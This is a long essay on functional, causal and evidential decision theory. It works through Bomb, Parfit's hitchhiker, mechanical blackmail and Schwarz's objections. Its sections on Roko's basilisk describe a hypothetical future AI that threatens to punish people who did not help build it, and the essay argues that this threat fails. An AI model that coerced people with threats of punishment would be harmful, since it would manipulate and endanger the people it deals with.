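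Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, the right choice depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill's description leaves open, as Wei Dai pointed out in the comments. If it saw an empty box, the predictor forecast her response to an empty box. Her response to a visible bomb then doesn't affect where he put it, so she should take Right. The problem is hard for FDT only if the simulation saw the bomb and the note, as she does now.

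Suppose that it did. Let D be the loss, in dollars, that she would consider as bad as burning to death. A trillion trillion is 10^24, so the chance of an error is 10^−24. Fiona compares two outputs for the input "there is a bomb in Left":

- **Right:** the predictor almost certainly foresees this and plants the bomb, so she pays $100. Her expected loss is very nearly $100.
- **Left:** the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she takes it for nothing. In one case in 10^24 he is wrong and she burns. Her expected loss is D × 10^−24.

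Left is better for Fiona unless she values her life at more than about $10^26. If she values it at a trillion dollars, her expected loss from Left is a trillionth of a dollar. So she takes Left even though she sees the bomb and believes it is there.

The theory does imply this, so people who object to it have not misunderstood FDT. A supporter who says that Fiona would avoid a bomb she can see is mistaken. Under FDT, she would avoid it only if she valued her life at more than $10^26. Someone who valued their life that highly would refuse $100 to take a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of dying, and people accept far greater risks to save much less money.

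The extreme numbers may distort people's reactions. One commenter described a button that pays $100 and carries the same tiny chance of burning the person who presses it. The commenter thought most people wouldn't press it, whatever their decision theory. The suggested remedy was to replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and make the predictor less accurate. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Fiona's expected loss is then $99 if she would take Right and $10 if she would take Left. When she sees the fine in Left, she still takes Left and loses $1,000 when she could have paid $100, which is less horrifying than choosing the bomb but just as odd.

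*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by Bentham's Bulldog, gives a case that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if he predicts that she will painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Suppose waking up is worth $1,000,000 to her and losing the leg costs her $300,000. If her function returns "cut", she can expect 0.999 × $700,000 = $699,300. If it returns "don't cut", she can expect 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Under FDT, she should cut off her leg, even though she has already been awake for thirty years. Her problem is the same as the hitchhiker's, except that her sacrifice does nobody any good. People who think the hitchhiker should pay but this woman should keep her leg were probably thinking of what the hitchhiker owes the driver.

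### Useful dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill draws from Bomb a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each option would give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most. FDT violates this principle in Bomb, and also when the agent sees two full boxes.

MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog accept that an agent may be better off for being disposed to take Left, but they deny that this makes taking it rational. MacAskill proposes that decision theorists should apply CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else they want to assess. They could then say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, at least where other people can tell what sort of person she is. He thinks someone with the best character will sometimes act irrationally,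 and he sees no contradiction in that.

FDT's defenders answer that Guaranteed Payoffs is based on the wrong point of view. Demski compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver compares the agent's critics to people who call the passengers on a crashed plane fools for boarding it. Among 10^24 agents who would all take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100 each.

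These comparisons leave out what makes Bomb disturbing, which is that the agent can still pay $100 and live. The gambler has already lost and the passengers are already in the air, so they have no choice left to make.

Vaniver has a better example, in which the loser does have a choice. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. If she loses, she owes him $100, but nobody can make her pay. If she wins, he owes her $200, but he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50 from the bet. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would never pay after losing, so she never collects after winning, and the bet is worth nothing to her. Many people will feel that the loser should pay, but as with the hitchhiker, part of that feeling may come from the thought that people should settle their debts.

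Yudkowsky and Soares have a more direct argument. Carl and Eve would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they knew they would face two transparent boxes. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. They add that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT advises its followers to stop using it for future problems of this kind as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT gives this advice and hold that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time.

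The critics argue that even if an agent should bind herself to a choice, it doesn't follow that she should act as though she had, because only the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this inference as a requirement on rationality without proving it, much as MacAskill treats Guaranteed Payoffs.

Comparing results doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides compare different groups of agents. Those who would take Left do best among all the agents a predictor might study, while those who take Right do best among the agents who are looking at a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that it depends on what the parent knows. He would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what a long-dead predictor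 had put in her boxes, but CDT if he did.

### Could she be the simulation?

Some defenders of FDT argue that taking Left is sensible even from the agent's own point of view. The predictor in Bomb simulated her, and the simulation saw a bomb too. Stuart Armstrong argued in reply to MacAskill that an agent who sees the bomb is therefore almost certainly the simulation. If she is, taking Left won't burn anyone, and it will lead the predictor to leave the real box empty.

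The chance that she is the simulation depends on what she is going to do. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be any version of herself that sees the bomb. If she is someone who takes Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real woman sees one only once in 10^24 cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is someone who takes Right, both see a bomb, so she has only a 50% chance of being the simulation. Taking Left would then carry a 50% chance of burning to death, which is an excellent reason to pay $100 to avoid it. The argument therefore reassures an agent who already expects to take Left, but it gives her no reason to change her mind if she expects to take Right and weighs her options by their effects.

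The reply also covers fewer cases than FDT does. Armstrong says that if the predictor didn't simulate her and she knows he predicted Right, she should take Right. FDT makes no such exception, because Fiona's calculation would be the same if the predictor had worked from accurate notes on how she reasons. The reply isn't specific to FDT either, since Neal uses the same idea to argue that CDT recommends taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor.

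Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to the argument that he might be the simulation. The first is that he knows he isn't, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A defender can answer that a model that predicts a conscious person so well would have to be conscious itself, but this is a large claim about minds to rest a decision theory on. The second objection is that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent. If he were the simulation, he would care about what happened to the simulation and would have no reason to save somebody else $100.

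Dai thinks one version of the Bomb argument works because of this kind of selfishness. An agent may care specially about whichever person she is, and not about her copies. She can then reason that if she is the simulation, her choice won't matter to her, and that if she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right. Updateless theories can't represent her values, because they rank whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". Dai suspects that many humans have such values.

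Someone answered that even this agent, before opening her eyes, would want to commit to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she had made no such commitment and that Right was now the rational choice given her values. He wasn't sure how to answer her, except by showing that something is wrong with being selfish in this way.

### Keeping faith with one's past self

Soares's correspondent at MIRI raised much the same objection, writing that FDT may be best before the event, but that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best for her given what she has learned. Soares replied that anyone who can commit herself to future behaviour should commit now to acting as FDT recommends in every problem that begins in her future. He has done so himself. He says that when he faces two full boxes, he needs no special ritual to leave the $1,000, and can simply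 decide to act as he would have committed to act. He adds that some people may lack the willpower, just as some may lack the will to do what is morally right.

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests presenting FDT's advice as something like cooperating with one's past self, separate from the question of which act is rational. An agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. She then pays the driver, leaves the $1,000 and takes Left, much as someone keeps a promise she has come to regret. She needn't believe that any of these acts is in her interest at the time. Schmied hopes that people who find FDT's recommendations absurd will accept them more easily in this form.

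Academic philosophers have a related debate about resoluteness, which is sticking to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of these arguments distinguish evaluating actions directly from evaluating procedures for deliberation, and defend following a beneficial procedure even when it leads to a choice one doesn't prefer. Critics of FDT can therefore find both support and opposition in their own field.

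Schmied's proposal changes the theory even where it leaves the advice the same. Under FDT, taking Left is the rational act, but the proposal allows that it may be an irrational act to which the agent has bound herself. Dai objected that the meaning of "rational" mattered more than making the recommendations palatable. He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational while a simpler account might still be possible. Schmied answered that the framing was a way to start a conversation, not a final view. The summary of Schmied's series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, says that the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that those commitments are true.

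The advice stays the same only if the agent commits herself before the predictor makes his forecast. According to Soares, a causal agent who commits herself today will agree to act like Fiona in problems that begin later, because her commitment can affect forecasts not yet made, but she has no such reason to include problems that have already begun. In Bomb, the predictor made his only forecast long ago and then died. If the agent committed herself after his death, her commitment had no effect on where he put the bomb, so CDT gives her no reason to extend it to his boxes. Fiona takes Left even if she has never committed herself to anything.

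## Do the theories tell agents to give in to threats?

Fiona takes other people's predictions of her into account when she decides, so it may seem that anyone who can predict her can coerce her. The best-known form of this belief comes from Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help build it. Some popular accounts suggest that people who accept timeless decision theory (TDT) have a special reason to fear it.

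In the standard blackmail problem for these theories, an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay, while agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) pay. The blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay, so the FDT agent does best by being someone who would refuse.

### Roko's post and its deletion

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued in a post that a powerful future AI with good aims might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more. According to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Roko's basilisk*, he thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they could better foresee what it would do.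 Reading the post therefore seemed to put people in danger, so the idea was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Roko meant this as an objection to building such an AI, and specifically to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for a procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) quotes a commenter who told Roko that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks, not donations. Roko answered that he sided with the mob and wanted a design that couldn't use such threats.

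Yudkowsky replied angrily. He deleted the post and all the discussion beneath it within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. He also banned the subject from the site, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

He already answered whether to yield in his reply, where he wrote that an obvious solution was for people to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". An acausal trade is a bargain between parties who have no contact and must predict each other. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out TDT well enough to prove formally that this solution was right. But he warned readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, which made the danger sound real.

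On Reddit, he later said that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had feared that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit that could justify the risk of spreading the idea. He called removing the post "a huge mistake". In another comment that RationalWiki quotes, he said that under his decision theories "rational agents ignore blackmail threats".

### How the story became attached to TDT

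The ban gave LessWrong's users little chance to explain on their own site what they thought of the argument, and other people explained it instead. In 2014, David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that for someone committed to TDT, "thinking about this sort of trade literally makes it more likely to happen." He wrote that if the basilisk saw that blackmail would get you to help it, it would blackmail you. He added that people who don't accept the underlying theories feel no temptation to bow down to it.

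Auerbach is right that a rational blackmailer would threaten someone on whom threats work. But he assumes that threats work on people who follow TDT, which is the point in dispute.

Other outlets made the link more loosely or left out Roko's purpose. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* introduces TDT as a way for two identical AI agents to cooperate, then moves directly to Roko's scenario. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents the scenario as a dilemma in which an all-powerful AI might punish us for eternity unless we help create it. *Business Insider* told readers they had better help the robots. Bensinger points out that such reports turn an argument against building the AI into an argument for helping it. He adds that the sites claiming people used the basilisk to raise money never cite anyone who did.

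Few people on LessWrong seem to have been worried about the basilisk. In a 2016 survey of its wider community, 1,275 of 1,606 respondents (79.4%) said they had never felt anxiety about it. Another 11.8% said they had, but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent the whole community. The figures also measure anxiety about the argument, not acceptance of it.

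### What the argument assumes

Roko's conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which have nothing to do with decision theory:

- Someone will build an immensely powerful AI with good aims.
- The AI will want people to have built it sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
- It will be willing to punish people if the prospect of punishment makes them help.
- Some people alive today can foresee its behaviour well enough for their expectations to depend on what it will really do.
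- It will be able to work out who they were and what they did, and to punish either them or simulated copies whose suffering matters to them.
- People who foresee the punishment will help in order to avoid it.
- The AI will carry out its threat against those who didn't help, even though punishing them can no longer cause anyone to have helped.

Roko's argument uses TDT mainly to explain why the AI would carry out the punishment, whereas Auerbach treats it as the reason the victim gives in. The Alignment Forum illustrates this with Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, an agent who will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice is certain of this, she has an ordinary reason to leave the money. Carl, the CDT agent, would leave it too, because doing so would cause Bob to treat him well.

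Bob's behaviour is harder to explain, because by the time he exists, Alice has either left the money or not. If Bob followed CDT, he would see no point in spending resources to punish her, and Alice could predict this and ignore him. If he followed TDT, he might reason that his decision also determines what Alice predicted about him, and so whether she paid, which could give him a reason to carry out the threat.

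The misreading has some basis. An agent who can keep a costly promise can also carry out a costly threat, so theories like TDT might make some agents more dangerous. In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky conceded that the obvious reply to Roko, that punishing people later achieves nothing, is an argument from CDT. Anyone who rejects CDT's advice to defect against a psychological twin therefore has to reconsider that reply. But whether Bob gains anything from his threat still depends on how Alice responds.

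### Mechanical blackmail

The FDT paper uses a problem called mechanical blackmail to test how agents respond to threats. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it himself, and it will stop only if the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours.

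The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts she would pay if she learned it was running. His predictions are perfect. When the program starts, it automatically sends her a letter demanding the money. Suppose the letter has arrived.

Carl and Eve, the EDT agent, both reason that the program is already running, so paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. They both pay. Carl kept his money in XOR blackmail because refusing would only have been a sign of termites, but here refusing would cause the loss.

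Fiona instead asks what her decision function should return when its input is the letter. She compares two hypotheticals:

- **Her function returns "pay".** The blackmailer predicts this and runs the program. The letter arrives, she pays, and she loses $1,000.
- **Her function returns "refuse".** The blackmailer predicts this and doesn't run the program. No letter arrives, and she loses nothing.

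Refusing is better by $1,000, so the agent refuses. The $1,000,000 loss doesn't appear in either hypothetical, because a perfect predictor never runs the program against someone who would refuse.

| Agent | Imagined loss from paying | Imagined loss from refusing | Choice | What happens to such an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (CDT) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay | Gets the letter and loses $1,000 |
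| Eve (EDT) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay | Gets the letter and loses $1,000 |
| Fiona (FDT) | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse | Gets no letter and loses nothing |

Carl and Eve are easy targets because the blackmailer predicts that they will pay, not because they are predictable, since he can predict all three equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both would spend money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. With these figures, doing so would be worth up to $1,000 to them.

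If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor and Fiona would refuse, she will never receive a letter. Her response to a letter matters only through his forecast. This is why she can imagine that there is no letter even when she is holding one, though that may seem unfair. A blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes poses a harder problem for FDT, because he could send a letter to someone who will refuse.

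### An earlier version and a harder one

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) introduced the problem, with an AI that trades on the stock market as the victim. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. An AI that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, although it would have been better off as the kind of AI that refuses.

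Soares and Fallenstein show that it doesn't always help for the trader to modify itself to refuse before anyone threatens it. Suppose the researcher already has a copy of the trader's original program and will base his prediction on that copy, but the trader still has time to modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus.

A CDT trader reasons that changing itself now has no effect on the copy, so the modification can't prevent the threat and would only make the trader lose $150 million instead of $100 million if the threat came. If it were sure that the threat was coming, it would pay $49 million to avoid being modified. A trader that reasoned like Fiona would recognize that the researcher is studying the copy to work out the same decision the trader is now making. If the trader chooses to refuse, he will predict this and won't use the virus.

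These results apply to FDT and to updateless theories. They are less certain for Yudkowsky's 2010 version of TDT, in which an agent updates on what she has seen and then compares her options. After receiving the letter, she would seem to rule out the case in which nobody sent it, and so pay as Carl does. Yudkowsky's remark that his theories tell agents to ignore blackmail therefore fits FDT better than the original TDT.

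This problem doesn't arise with the basilisk, because its supposed victims haven't received anything like a letter. They haven't observed the AI or any punishment, and have only encountered an argument that an AI might punish them. A TDT agent can therefore still treat the AI's future policy as depending on how she responds to the idea of that policy.

### The countess and the baron

Another possible source of the misreading appeared four months before Roko's post. Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron considers blackmailing a countess over their affair. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility. If she pays him, 10 units pass from her to him. Before acting, he works out how she would respond to each tactic open to him:

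| The baron's tactic | The countess's response | His result | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Doesn't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | Pays | 10 | −10 |

He chooses the last tactic and she pays. Armstrong introduces this as Yudkowsky's model, so a reader could easily conclude that the countess should pay under Yudkowsky's theory.

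She pays because the model requires her to treat the baron's tactic as fixed. A commenter asked why she couldn't have committed beforehand never to respond to blackmail. If she would refuse whatever he did, the last tactic would give him −100 instead of 10. He would do better to keep quiet, and she would lose nothing. An FDT countess gets this result without a prior commitment, because she recognizes that the baron chose his tactic by predicting her response.

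Armstrong compares the baron to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, where the player must also accept the predictor's rule for filling the box as fixed. But the predictor would follow his rule whatever he expected the player to do, while the baron adopts his rule only because he expects it to work. Fiona can therefore accept the predictor's rule and take one box, but still refuse to pay the baron.

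Armstrong notes that the two nobles can't both treat the other's choice as fixed. The model doesn't show which of them would be justified in doing so in a real dispute. Fiona's refusal makes sense only if the baron's choice depends on a prediction of her choice.

### Why the basilisk fails

The same reasoning applies to Roko's AI. Suppose that a person's help would be worth $1,000 to the AI, that punishing her would cost it $10, and that the two can predict each other perfectly, as the argument requires.

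| What she would do | If the AI's policy is to punish those who don't help | If its policy is to leave them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help if she foresees punishment | It gains $1,000 and punishes nobody | It gains nothing |
| Refuse whatever she foresees | It gains nothing and spends $10 | It gains nothing and spends nothing |

The AI has a reason to threaten someone only if she would give in. An FDT agent takes this into account when she compares her options, so she refuses. The assumption that people who foresee the punishment will help is therefore false for FDT agents, even though following FDT is supposed to make them vulnerable.

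The assumption that the AI will carry out its threat then fails too, even if the AI follows FDT. Under FDT, punishing people who refuse would make sense if others had helped because they predicted the punishment. But if this person would refuse either way, no decision by the AI would have made her help. Punishing her costs $10 and gains nothing, whether the AI considers only the effects of its act or everything that depends on its decision function.

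The remaining assumptions are doubtful, but neither TDT nor FDT rules them out. Nobody knows whether anyone will build such an AI. Yudkowsky saw about zero chance that one faithful to human values would torture people for not helping, since torture is contrary to those values. Reconstructing a dead person accurately might require information that no longer exists, and some people may not care what happens to a copy of themselves.

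It is also very doubtful that anyone alive could foresee the AI's behaviour in enough detail. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be. The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never had to carry it out, so its victims would need to know it well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. They have no reason to work that hard to make themselves vulnerable.

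These doubts matter because refusing doesn't protect people from an AI that would punish them for not helping regardless of what it had predicted about them, perhaps out of spite. Fiona would then have to compare what she would lose by helping with the chance and severity of the punishment, as Carl would. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that it is just as reasonable to imagine an AI with the opposite aims. RationalWiki compares this to the usual reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he punishes unbelievers. The reply is that a different god might punish people who believe for that reason, just as a different AI might punish those who helped the first one.

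### Telling a threat from an offer

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, refuses to pay the blackmailer, but in Parfit's hitchhiker she pays the driver who rescues her from the desert. In both cases, someone acted because he predicted that she would pay $1,000. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, would pay the blackmailer but not the driver.

Neither the blackmailer nor the driver would have acted as he did if he had predicted that Fiona would refuse. She treats the two cases differently because of what would have happened to her instead. The blackmailer would have left her alone, and she would have been better off, whereas the driver would have left her in the desert, and she would have been much worse off.

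| Case | If he predicts that she will pay | If he predicts that she will refuse | Fiona's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | He runs the program and she loses $1,000 | He does nothing and she loses nothing | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | He drives her to the city and she loses $1,000 | He leaves her and she loses $1,000,000 | Pay |
| A blackmailer who runs the program whatever he predicts | She loses $1,000 | She loses $1,000,000 | Pay |

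In the last case, the blackmailer would have acted the same way even if he had predicted that Fiona would refuse. Her refusal can't deter him, so she pays the smaller sum. He is morally no better than the other blackmailer, but for Fiona's decision his program is more like a fire she can pay to put out.

Fiona can make each of these choices by comparing the two hypotheticals, without a definition of a threat. But she needs to know what the other person would have done if he had predicted refusal, which is often unclear outside invented examples. Suppose a landowner has always let his neighbours drink from his well, and now says he will fence it off unless they pay him. He is making an offer if he wants the fence anyway and would accept money to do without it, but a threat if he would never have mentioned a fence to people he expected to refuse. His words are the same in both cases, and the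 neighbours may be unable to tell which it is.

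## Do the theories tell agents never to give in?

FDT recommends giving in to some threats. An FDT agent refuses if being someone who would refuse prevents enough threats to outweigh the harm she suffers when one comes anyway. Otherwise she pays. In the mechanical blackmail problem, she refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a thousand people who would refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which Fiona, their FDT agent, pays a blackmailer. It is easy to see why people think she never pays, because most discussions assume a perfect predictor, against whom refusing has no downside. Yudkowsky also says that rational agents ignore blackmail threats, without mentioning exceptions. He and Soares write that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas", and a few paragraphs after the case in which Fiona pays, they defend refusing to pay "in real life!"

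### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

In mechanical blackmail, a program will publish a secret that costs the agent $1,000,000 unless she sends the blackmailer $1,000. He wants to run it only against people who will pay. Suppose he always recognizes a payer but sometimes mistakes a refuser for one, and let e be the probability of that mistake. Fiona's expected losses are:

- **Paying:** the letter always comes, and she loses $1,000.
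- **Refusing:** the letter comes with probability e, and she then loses $1,000,000. Her expected loss is e × $1,000,000.

The two are equal when e is 0.1%. Below that she refuses, and above it she pays.

| Chance that he threatens a refuser by mistake | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Fiona's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | Refuse |
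| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.09% as an example where she refuses and 0.011% as an example where she pays. The second number doesn't fit their other figures, since refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%.

The last row of the table may surprise people who know FDT from Newcomb's problem. Fiona leaves $1,000 in a box when the predictor is right 99% of the time, but she pays a blackmailer who is wrong about 1% of refusers. In Newcomb's problem, being predictable usually wins her the large sum. If she refuses blackmail, she loses a large sum whenever the blackmailer misjudges her, so even rare mistakes are expensive.

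If 10,000 people in her position would all pay, they lose $10 million in total. If they would all refuse and the error rate is 0.09%, nine of them get letters and the group loses $9 million. At an error rate of 0.11%, eleven get letters and the group loses $11 million.

At 0.09%, refusing is the better policy for the group, but it is a disaster for nine of its members. If Fiona is one of the nine, she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and she still refuses. She can't refuse in general and make an exception this once, because the blackmailer is trying to predict what she would do with a letter in her hand. If her decision function returned "pay" in that situation, he would threaten her every time. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares say that she wouldn't want to switch to CDT for the occasion.

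### How much a blackmailer can demand

The threshold depends on the sums involved. If the demand is d and the harm is h, Fiona refuses when

e < d / h

The less he demands, the more accurate he has to be for her to refuse. If he demands $100,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in harm, she refuses as long as he is wrong about fewer than 10% of refusers. If he demands $1 and threatens the same harm, she refuses only if he is wrong about fewer than one in a million.

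A blackmailer who understands this can get some money out of her. Suppose everyone knows his error rate is 0.09%. Fiona would refuse to pay $1,000, but she would pay $800, because refusing has an expected cost of $900. Carl, the CDT agent, would pay anything up to $1,000,000 once the letter had arrived. So FDT doesn't make Fiona immune to extortion by a fallible blackmailer, but it limits the amount he can get from her to $900.

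### A threatener who ignores predictions

Some people make threats without considering who will give in. Fiona pays a man who runs the program against everyone whose secrets he can find, because refusing can't deter him. If he demanded $1,200,000, she and Carl would both refuse, because paying would cost them more than the harm would.

She often won't know which kind of threatener she is dealing with. Suppose that, before any letter came, she thought there was a probability u that he threatens everyone, and a probability 1 − u that he predicts perfectly. If she refuses to pay, she loses u × $1,000,000 on average, so she should pay if u is above 0.1%. To refuse, she has to be more than 99.9% sure that he would have left her alone if he had expected her to refuse. Few real threateners predict well enough to justify that much confidence.

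She relies on how likely she thought it was, before the letter arrived, that he threatens everyone. A perfect predictor would never write to a refuser, so she could take the letter as proof that he does. But if she paid for that reason, she would be a payer, and a perfect predictor would write to her too, so the letter would not be evidence that he threatens everyone.

The figures so far assume that every payer gets a letter. In most real settings, a blackmailer reaches only some of the people he would like to threaten. Let t be the chance that a payer gets a threat, with e still the chance that a refuser does. Paying costs t × d on average and refusing costs e × h, so she refuses when

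e / t < d / h

For example, suppose one payer in 100 and one refuser in 10,000 gets a letter demanding $1,000, and the threatened harm is $1,000,000. Refusers are threatened a hundred times less often, but Fiona should still pay, because a payer loses $10 on average and a refuser loses $100. To decide whether to refuse, she needs to know how much rarer refusing makes threats, not just that it makes them rarer.

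The case is harder when a threatener has deliberately stopped predicting how people will respond. He may have reasoned that people like Fiona pay anyone who threatens everybody, and decided to become such a person. His policy then depends on a prediction about her, and he wouldn't have adopted it if he had expected her to refuse. But if he would have threatened everybody whatever he expected, her refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat. She should refuse the man who adopted the policy to exploit her and pay the man who would have had it anyway, but their letters may be identical, and FDT gives her no way to distinguish them.

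### Paying some of the time

Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona only two choices in mechanical blackmail, always paying or always refusing. She may have a better option if she can also use a truly random number to decide, and the blackmailer can predict the odds but not the number.

The program hurts him as much as it hurts her, so he loses $1,000,000 whenever she refuses. If she pays 99.9% of the time, his average gain from threatening her is

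0.999 × $1,000 − 0.001 × $1,000,000 = −$1

A blackmailer who cares about his average gain will leave her alone. If he threatens her by mistake, she will almost certainly pay. Her average loss from a letter is 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,999, whereas someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000. If he makes this mistake 0.11% of the time, she loses about $2.20 on average, compared with $1,000 if she always paid and $1,100 if she always refused.

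So an agent can deter this blackmailer while giving in to nearly every threat that reaches her. The result depends on how much he would lose by publishing. If he would lose only $10, she would have to refuse about 99% of the time to make threatening her unprofitable. The result also depends on whether he takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusal into account. If he runs the program against anyone who will probably pay, he will run it against her.

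### Schwarz's Blackmail case

Schwarz objects to FDT's refusals even where the theory does recommend them. In his example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, his secret also comes out and both suffer, so he would do better to pay. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If Donald were known to be irrational enough to expose her anyway, she wouldn't try.

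Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off with that reputation but denies that this makes refusing rational. He gives a case in which you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and says that of course you should pay. FDT recommends refusing because someone who wouldn't pay would probably never have received the threat. Schwarz can't see how that is relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

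He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could find herself in this position. He also specifies that she is certain she will never be in a similar position again. This rules out the most common reason for refusing to pay, that paying encourages blackmailers to come back. That reason has nothing to do with FDT. Carl would also refuse if he expected that paying $1,000 now would lead to further demands costing him more than $999,000.

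### What FDT recommends for one dollar

Whether FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. If ruin would cost Fiona $1,000,000, the threshold is one mistake per million refusers. At a rate of one in 10,000, a refuser can expect to lose $100, so Fiona pays the dollar, but at one in ten million the expected loss is only 10 cents, so she refuses.

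A commenter called James made this point under *On Functional Decision Theory* in October 2022. He said that if there is some chance that the blackmailer threatens people unconditionally, FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough, and that the theory can be used to calculate how small. He listed this among the post's major mistakes. Schwarz replied that FDT may recommend paying the dollar, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but that it recommends refusing in some cases where the blackmailer is highly reliable. He asked whether James disagreed and, if not, where the major mistake was.

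Both are right about what the theory implies. Schwarz's case works against FDT only if the blackmailer is far more accurate than anyone has reason to expect. Lowering the price to $1 makes refusing look more foolish, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusing. Still, one possible case is enough for his objection, and a blackmailer with an error rate of one in ten million provides it. Fiona would open the letter, know that the blackmailer had misjudged her, and accept ruin to save a dollar.

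### The defenders' reply

FDT's defenders answer that this case has to be weighed against all the threats she never receives. One commenter argued in 2019 that a follower of FDT can't be in Schwarz's situation at all if the blackmailer is perfect. If he is fallible, the commenter argued, the situations in which FDT does worse are less likely than those in which it does better. With the figures above, ten million payers would lose $10 million in total, while ten million refusers would lose $1,000,000, all of it borne by one of them.

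Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he thinks this is the wrong test. He would compare how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. An agent who already has a blackmail letter does much better if she follows CDT. He concedes that he can't prove his test is the right one, as he had conceded that neither side could prove its verdict on the $1 case from neutral premises.

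This is the same disagreement as the one over MacAskill's Bomb, and some defenders give a similar reply. Another commenter quoted the LessWrong user dxu, who argued that the person with the letter could be either the real agent or a hypothetical version of her, depending on whether she decides to pay. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This seems correct if we take dxu's words literally. The defensible version of dxu's argument is that the blackmailer's forecast depends on how the agent would respond to a letter. Fiona's calculation already includes that dependence, which explains why she refuses but gives Schwarz no new reason to agree.

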